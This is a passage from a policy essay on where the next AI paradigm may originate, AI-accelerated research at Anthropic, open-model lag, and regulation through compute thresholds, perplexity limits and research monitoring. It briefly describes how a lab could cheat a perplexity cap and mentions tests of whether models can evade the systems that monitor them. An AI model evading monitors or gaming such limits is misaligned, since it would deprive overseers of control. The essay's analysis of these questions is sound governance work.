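
In the eight cases, ideas moved freely between incumbents and outsiders. Google's engineers read about AlexNet, and the Berkeley group borrowed parts of the transformer for its diffusion model. Incumbents now share much less of their research.

For example, in an unusually open exercise in 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

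Secrecy at large laboratories hurts outsiders more than incumbents. A university group has to publish to get credit, so incumbents can still read its papers, while the group has to work from whatever the incumbents last made public. Some outsiders will spend years rediscovering things that a large laboratory already knows. Over time this should lower the chance that an outsider finds the next paradigm first, though nobody has measured by how much.

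Secrecy could help an outsider keep its lead. Incumbents' researchers took up earlier outside methods within about a year, but they could read how those methods worked. A start-up that sold access to a model without describing it would be harder to copy. Secrecy might not delay rivals for long, since OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret and DeepSeek roughly matched the model about four months later. Employees who change jobs can also take secrets with them, and a small company may be less able than a large one to keep out spies. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks China could probably steal the training recipe even from today's leading laboratories.

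Forecasters lose something as well, since any future list of inventions will leave out the ones that incumbents keep secret.

### AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the incumbents in the eight cases had this kind of help.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looked at data on unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Growth in training compute didn't explain the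 change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If computing grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments, which Cotra treats as equally important:

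rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Making the left side two to three times larger with the same computing takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its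 AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

They reached this date in several ways:

- They extended the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, which gave July or September 2027.
- They extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does, which gave late 2027.
- They extended employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, which gave mid-2028.
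- They took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Adding their estimate for May 2026 made the date later.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most rely on data from one company. METR could publish only part of its evidence, and the forecasters say they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors.

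If they are right, the probability of arrival should be much lower than 0.4. The Lindy formula gives only a 10% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within a year, though faster research would raise that chance. A new paradigm might still come later, but an incumbent would probably own the AI researchers that found it.

### Who benefits from cheap research labour

Small groups can also buy AI research labour. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test called FrontierML, in which AI agents get $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data for each of 21 machine learning tasks. In 28% of attempts, the agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

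| Researcher | Gain with $10 | Gain with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 56.0 points | 66.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 points | 58.8 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 25.5 points | 29.6 points |

Clark reports that Opus 5.5 with $200 scored slightly better than a human with $10. A graduate student can therefore use a fairly good assistant for little money. But incumbents own the best assistants, and they can use stronger versions before anyone else and refuse to sell them.

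Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of how much cheap AI labour could narrow the gap. Suppose a small group has a hundredth of an incumbent's research labour and a thousandth of its computing power for experiments. It would find improvements at √(1/100 × 1/1,000), or about 1/316, of the incumbent's rate. If AI gave both sides equal labour, the group's rate would rise about tenfold to √(1/1,000), or about 1/32 of the incumbent's, which is still far behind. In practice the labour wouldn't be equal, because AI systems doing research also need chips to run on.

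The formula describes steady improvement through experiments that need a lot of compute. If the next method takes as little compute to test as Byrnes expects, compute matters less and the group's disadvantage shrinks. Cheap AI labour therefore helps outsiders most if Byrnes is right.

Automated research may do more to remove incumbents' blind spots. Diffusion went five years without two changes that a few people at Berkeley then found by trying variations, each of which took about 3.5 GPU-days to train. A company with 10,000 similar chips could train a thousand variations in just over eight hours, and AI agents could write and check them without taking anyone off the company's main product. Someone would still have to choose the right goal, because agents trying to improve the measure used in 2015 would have rejected the version that made diffusion work.

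On balance, automating research seems to favour incumbents. They have better AI systems to do the research and more computing power to run them, and automation makes it easier for them to explore ideas that their own staff find unpromising.

### How long a lead lasts

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

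Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open model in October with the closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives an estimate of four to seven months for July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

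The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer gap is probably more accurate. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached these scores with private models months before they released anything.

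The best-funded AI companies are nearly tied. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and Google's latest model tied with another Anthropic model. Mertens and colleagues conclude from their study of language models that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to computing power than its rivals. An outsider would usually start with worse access than these companies.

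All of this evidence comes from copying within a paradigm, which is probably easier than copying a new paradigm. Developers who train open models already have the software, the text and engineers who have built similar models. They know that the approach works, and they can train on the answers of the leader's models. With a new paradigm, they might have only the knowledge that it works.

On Raschka's measure, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since o1's release. Llama 3.1, an ordinary LLM from Meta, was only 71 days behind at its release. But the difference may mean little, because Ergo took longer than R1 without any new paradigm to copy. Reasoning was also easy to copy, because it was an addition to LLMs and DeepSeek already had a good LLM. A method that replaced LLMs might take longer to copy.

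Rivals could also catch up more quickly. If the next method is a short algorithm that trains on a few chips, as Byrnes thinks, one employee could leak the whole method, and a rival would need only days or weeks to train its own version.

What counts as long enough depends on how fast the new method becomes powerful. As a crude model, suppose rivals are equally likely to catch up in any given month, and half of such leads end within *m* months. The chance that a lead lasts *T* months is then:

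2^(−*T* ÷ *m*)

| Time the outsider needs | If half of leads end within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 6% | 25% |

An outsider's lead should be compared with the time between rivals taking its method seriously and the method becoming decisive. Byrnes allows up to two years from obscurity to superintelligence, but if nobody notices until the last two weeks, even a three-month lead is enough. If the method looks impressive two years before it becomes decisive, as Greenblatt and Christiano would expect, the outsider will probably lose its lead or have to grow into an incumbent to keep it. How quickly the method goes from being taken seriously to being decisive therefore matters more than the exact length of the open-model gap, and no earlier paradigm shift gives a good estimate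 of that speed.

### Evidence that would change the estimates

A new paradigm would become less likely to arrive if METR or a similar organization found a twofold acceleration at a second company, using tests of long, messy work as well as tasks with clear answers. It would become more likely if larger LLMs stopped improving much, or if 2028 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, since current forecasts would then have failed and other methods would have had two more years to develop.

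The most informative result about where the next paradigm will originate would be an outsider's model that beat transformers at several sizes, using equal computing power, by a margin that grew with size. One good score on a set of puzzles would be much weaker evidence. Evidence that incumbents were putting serious resources into alternatives would make an incumbent origin more likely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power. Those reports could help if they separated work on new methods from work on LLMs.

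If a start-up kept a clear lead for a year while incumbents openly tried to copy it, that would be strong evidence for the small-group view. Nothing like this has happened in the eight cases. If incumbents matched the start-up within three or four months, or if one of them bought one of the new companies soon after its first success, that would support Alexander. How quickly an unusual method improves once it does anything useful also matters, because incumbents might not have time to respond if it went from a minor curiosity to matching the best LLMs in a few weeks.

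## What the history implies for regulation

The European Union and California both use training compute thresholds to decide which AI developers their strictest rules cover. Officials can measure compute fairly easily, and the most capable models have usually used a lot of it. But in seven of the eight shifts, the first demonstration that the method worked used less training compute than either threshold. The probable exception is o1, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published.

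### The lines in European and Californian law

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will, and then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model below it based on test results or number of users.

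California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, state officials must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

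The table compares both lines with earlier work and with the run that Byrnes expects to produce human-level AI:

| Work | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below the EU line | Times below California's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 20 million | 200 million |
| Transformer, all reported versions (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| GPT (2018) | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 125,000 | 1.25 million |
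| Diffusion on small photographs (2020) | At most 4 × 10¹⁹ | At least 250,000 | At least 2.5 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 32 | 320 |
| DeepSeek-R1, including V3 (2025) | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 | 25 |
| Byrnes's forecast | 2 × 10²² | 500 | 5,000 |

The diffusion figure assumes the chips ran at full speed, while the DeepSeek figure assumes they did useful work 40% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched o1 without reaching either threshold. OpenAI wouldn't have met California's revenue test when it released ChatGPT in 2022, because its sales were still far below $500 million.

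California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may already be too high to cover some leading models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A newcomer that trained only models like these would not count as a frontier developer, although a company that has trained even one model above the threshold still would.

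The legal definitions could also exclude models built with an unusual method. SB 53 covers "foundation models", which developers train on broad datasets, and a system that learned mostly from its own experience might not fit. The EU's definition depends more on what a model can do, but it excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video as together a sign that a model is general-purpose. Byrnes's forecast is a fifth of that, so officials might not look at such a model until someone noticed what it could do.

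### Catching a system or slowing a discovery

A regulator might want to catch the first dangerous system before its developer releases it or loses control of it, or to slow the discovery of the methods that would make such a system possible. Rules based on compute are much better suited to the first aim.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through computing power. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a government can restrict who gets them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Officials can count chips and operations. Only a few companies can design and make the best chips, or the machines that print them. Governments could therefore require reports of large runs, keep an international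 register of chips, or make several parties approve a risky run before it starts.

This works best if gains grow with scale, as the transformer's did. The groups with the most computing power will then usually be the first to reach a dangerous ability, even if the method came from somewhere else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes the related argument that better algorithms let more people build a given system but also let the largest developers build a stronger one. Governments may therefore get some warning from those developers before an ability spreads.

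Slowing discovery is harder because so many discoveries have been cheap. Barnett found that even a cap at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the 36 inventions in his list. He describes two kinds of cap. One would limit how many operations each group can use, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month, and the other would limit its chips, for example to five H100s. Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP would take 20 months under the first. Under the second:

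2 × 10²² ÷ (5 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days

The second limit would thus delay a single run by less than four months, and both limits are far stricter than anything in force. Barnett also points out that scarcity could push researchers towards low-compute methods, which a cap can't stop. On export controls, he concludes that rival countries probably already have enough chips to keep inventing. But he warns against concluding that nobody can manage algorithmic progress, and thinks caps would have to work alongside other laws.

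The trend may gradually help regulators. If the growth Barnett measured continues, the compute used for a typical invention would reach the EU's threshold around mid-2030. But Barnett adds up the compute for every model in a paper, while the EU counts each model separately, so individual models could still fall below the threshold.

Byrnes thinks compute rules would fail at the first aim too. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that once someone has developed the new method, knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they run would be "only marginally helpful", since tens of thousands of groups could train superintelligence without one. If his estimate of the compute needed is roughly right, his conclusion is hard to dispute. Sastry and colleagues partly anticipate the problem, listing better algorithms and narrow but dangerous models that need little compute among the limits of their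 approach. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing, to protect privacy and avoid giving governments too much control, although most of the eight shifts began at that scale.

Compute rules are a reasonable way to find the next very large LLM, but they are poorly suited to finding a brain-like algorithm that runs on ten chips. A government that isn't sure which to expect has a reason to keep these rules, since they place no burden on small groups, and to look for another method to use alongside them.

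### Lower lines and rules for whole companies

The simplest change would be to lower the threshold every year. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would move down as algorithms improved. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If the EU's threshold fell at that rate, it would stand at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP after four years. A training run of that size costs roughly $170,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the rules would start to cover university groups and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

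A gradual schedule also assumes gradual progress. If a new method suddenly needed only a thousandth of the computing, the threshold would take more than six years to catch up. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objects to the whole approach, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies instead of models, based on, for example, how much a developer spends on AI research each year. These rules would cover a small, strange experiment inside Google as well as Google's largest model. They also fit the history of adoption, since incumbents' researchers usually took up outside methods within about a year. But during that year, the rules would not cover the outsider that developed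 the method. Noeri, which has $110 million and plans to replace large LLMs, would fall below any threshold meant for the biggest companies.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a company-based approach further. They want to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, leaving the rest for safety or serving customers. They admit that the simplest rule would count everything a company does, and accept that their own rule will sometimes count harmless work. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible. That is sensible for slowing progress with LLMs, where most gains come from large experiments, but it would also exempt work that needs as little compute as the transformer paper did.

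### Measuring what a model can do

If regulation is triggered by a model's measured ability, regulators don't have to guess how much compute a dangerous system needs. A model trained on one gaming chip would count as dangerous if it passed the same test as one trained in a data centre. The EU's power to designate smaller models already allows for this approach, and several laboratories have safety policies that depend on such tests.

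Testing is becoming less reliable, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Testers also have to know that a model exists. Byrnes expects the brain-like system he describes to reach superintelligence before anyone deploys it, even internally, so a test before release would come too late. Requiring every small developer to test regularly would partly solve this problem, but it would considerably burden people training harmless models.

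### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, proposes that laboratories agree among themselves to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

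The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well a model does this on text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = *e*^loss

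Suppose the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4 (lower is better for both), so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki's essay on 4 December, twelve days after it appeared. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but points out that it doesn't register reinforcement learning. Faisal's account of the reply sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of capabilities:

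| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable, so the measure would have missed the latest paradigm shift entirely. Of the five shifts first demonstrated in 2017 or later, it would also have missed learning from human feedback, which mostly changes a model after pretraining, and image diffusion, which doesn't predict text. The other two, transformers and language pretraining, do lower the loss on text.

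Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, and acknowledged the problem that it does not reflect later training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports it as one measure among several, but warns that different tokenisers and datasets make scores hard to compare between labs. The same post finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A METR employee it quotes still prefers perplexity to a limit on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity limit counts those gains even when a developer uses few chips.

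*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat such a limit. If a model never writes the letter Z because it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test makes its loss infinite, even though the model might be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from a genuine change of method, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling in missing ones.

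An unfamiliar method creates this difficulty even when nobody is trying to cheat. LeCun's networks predict a compressed description of a scene, and Silver's company wants to build systems that learn by trial and error. Neither approach has to produce a probability for the next word. A network like AlphaZero could become superhuman at some dangerous task and still have no meaningful perplexity. Laboratories could agree to add tests for such systems, but they would then rely on measured capability again, which has the problems METR describes.

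The pact would also affect laboratories and outsiders differently. An outsider with a new method wouldn't have signed it, and would gain time while the signatories waited. Groups that copy LLMs would gain too. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was about three months behind, so a six-month pause could erase the leaders' advantage, unless the followers slowed down once they had nothing newer to copy. OpenAI accepts part of this, writing in a separate policy statement that risky capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

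A limit on pretraining would make other methods more attractive to laboratories. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and use the delay to look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues expect unused discoveries to accumulate. Rivals could steal them, and a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. An agreement meant to slow one paradigm could therefore lead incumbents to search for the next.

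Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because a delay is useful even if some of the progress comes back later. They would prefer a version that also limited algorithmic progress in pretraining. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, has three parts:

- a capability score that companies measure after all training
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research

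Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories to check the results. Anthropic has said it plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These measures would handle a new method at a signatory much better than perplexity would, but they do nothing about a group that hasn't signed.

### Restricting research, or watching it

Some people would restrict the research itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should make it illegal to publish research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques. They would also ban groups of more than eight of the best 2024 GPUs unless they are monitored. These restrictions would directly serve the second aim. Byrnes, who would like powerful AI to come later, agrees that the danger comes from researchers who experiment with small models and publish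 the results. But he thinks that regulating them is "a hell of an ask" and so unlikely that discussing it wastes time.

He also expects people trying to replace LLMs to win over regulators. They often describe their work as making AI more controllable, robust or interpretable, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it. A campaign against LLMs could then increase support for the research he fears most.

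To stop the papers behind past paradigm shifts, officials would also have had to ban a great deal of ordinary science. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors when he described backpropagation, the diffusion researchers borrowed from the physics of ink spreading in water, and the transformer's inventors wanted better translation. A narrower ban on work that openly aims at more efficient training would be easier to write, and would have covered Chinchilla. But it would deprive outside researchers of the papers they use to check companies' claims, while companies could continue the work privately unless inspectors examined it on site.

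Watching the literature is much less drastic. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), proposed that governments build the capacity to measure AI progress continuously. For paradigm shifts, the low cost of invention would help the watchers. Maganur and Kejriwal counted about 45,000 AI papers that researchers posted online in 2025. If reviewers picked out one in a hundred and spent 10²⁰ FLOP testing each, more than twice what the transformer paper used, the bill would be modest:

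450 papers × 10²⁰ FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 110 million seconds, or about 31,000 chip-hours

At $2 an hour that is about $63,000 a year, and the reviewers' salaries would cost far more.

Such an office would probably have noticed the transformer in 2017, because it beat its rivals in its first paper. It would probably have passed over diffusion in 2015, which then looked no better than a GAN. Tests of this size would also not have shown Chinchilla's advantage. If Byrnes is right that the next method will look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes dangerous, there might be very little warning. Secretive start-ups don't publish, so the office might not see their methods. If it announced which obscure methods looked promising, it would show everyone else what to copy. It could keep its results confidential, though that would somewhat reduce public trust.

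### Public computing for universities

Governments can also change who does the research by giving universities chips and money. SB 53, for example, sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. The law that regulates the largest developers might therefore also help smaller ones compete with them.

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* argues for such support. It describes a study in which Joel Klinger and colleagues measured how widely about 100,000 AI papers were spread across topics. Diversity grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off in the mid-2010s and began to decline, even though far more people were publishing. Company research covered a narrower range of topics than university research, even when adjusted for the number of papers. It also concentrated on methods that need a lot of compute.

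The essay gives several reasons why a field might settle on one approach too early. Each advance in deep learning makes it worthwhile to build more chips and software for it, which makes alternatives look worse. Researchers competing for quick results also have little reason to develop a method that is currently second best. The essay recommends more public funding, computing and data, along with special attention to projects outside deep learning and some tolerance of failure.

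The study covers only published work and can't show that companies caused the narrowing. Concentrating on one approach might be efficient, as the essay acknowledges. Stanford and Berkeley also had less diverse research than their size would suggest, yet people at those two universities invented diffusion and made it work. Research diversity therefore doesn't reliably predict where a new method will come from, though it may still help a field have alternatives ready if the main one stalls.

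Public computing would widen who can take part. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can do about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, enough for one invention of the size Barnett expects in 2028 or 25,000 repeats of all the transformer paper's experiments. Public computing would also let more people check what companies say. Gundlach and colleagues had to estimate the transformer's advantage from networks with at most 29 million weights, and regulators would learn from a larger test whether the next dangerous system is likely to need a data centre.

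The same chips could speed up the discovery of that system. How much they would help depends on what is holding researchers back. If promising methods fail because researchers can't test them at large scale, public computing might make the next paradigm arrive noticeably sooner, though regulators would at least know who was using the cluster. If Byrnes is right, a few chips are enough, so computing isn't the obstacle. The OECD's other recommendation, to pay people to explore alternatives to deep learning, would then make more difference, and it would fund the kind of work he considers most dangerous. A government that shared his worry could reserve its chips for groups that test existing methods and study their safety, and leave the search for new methods to private funders.
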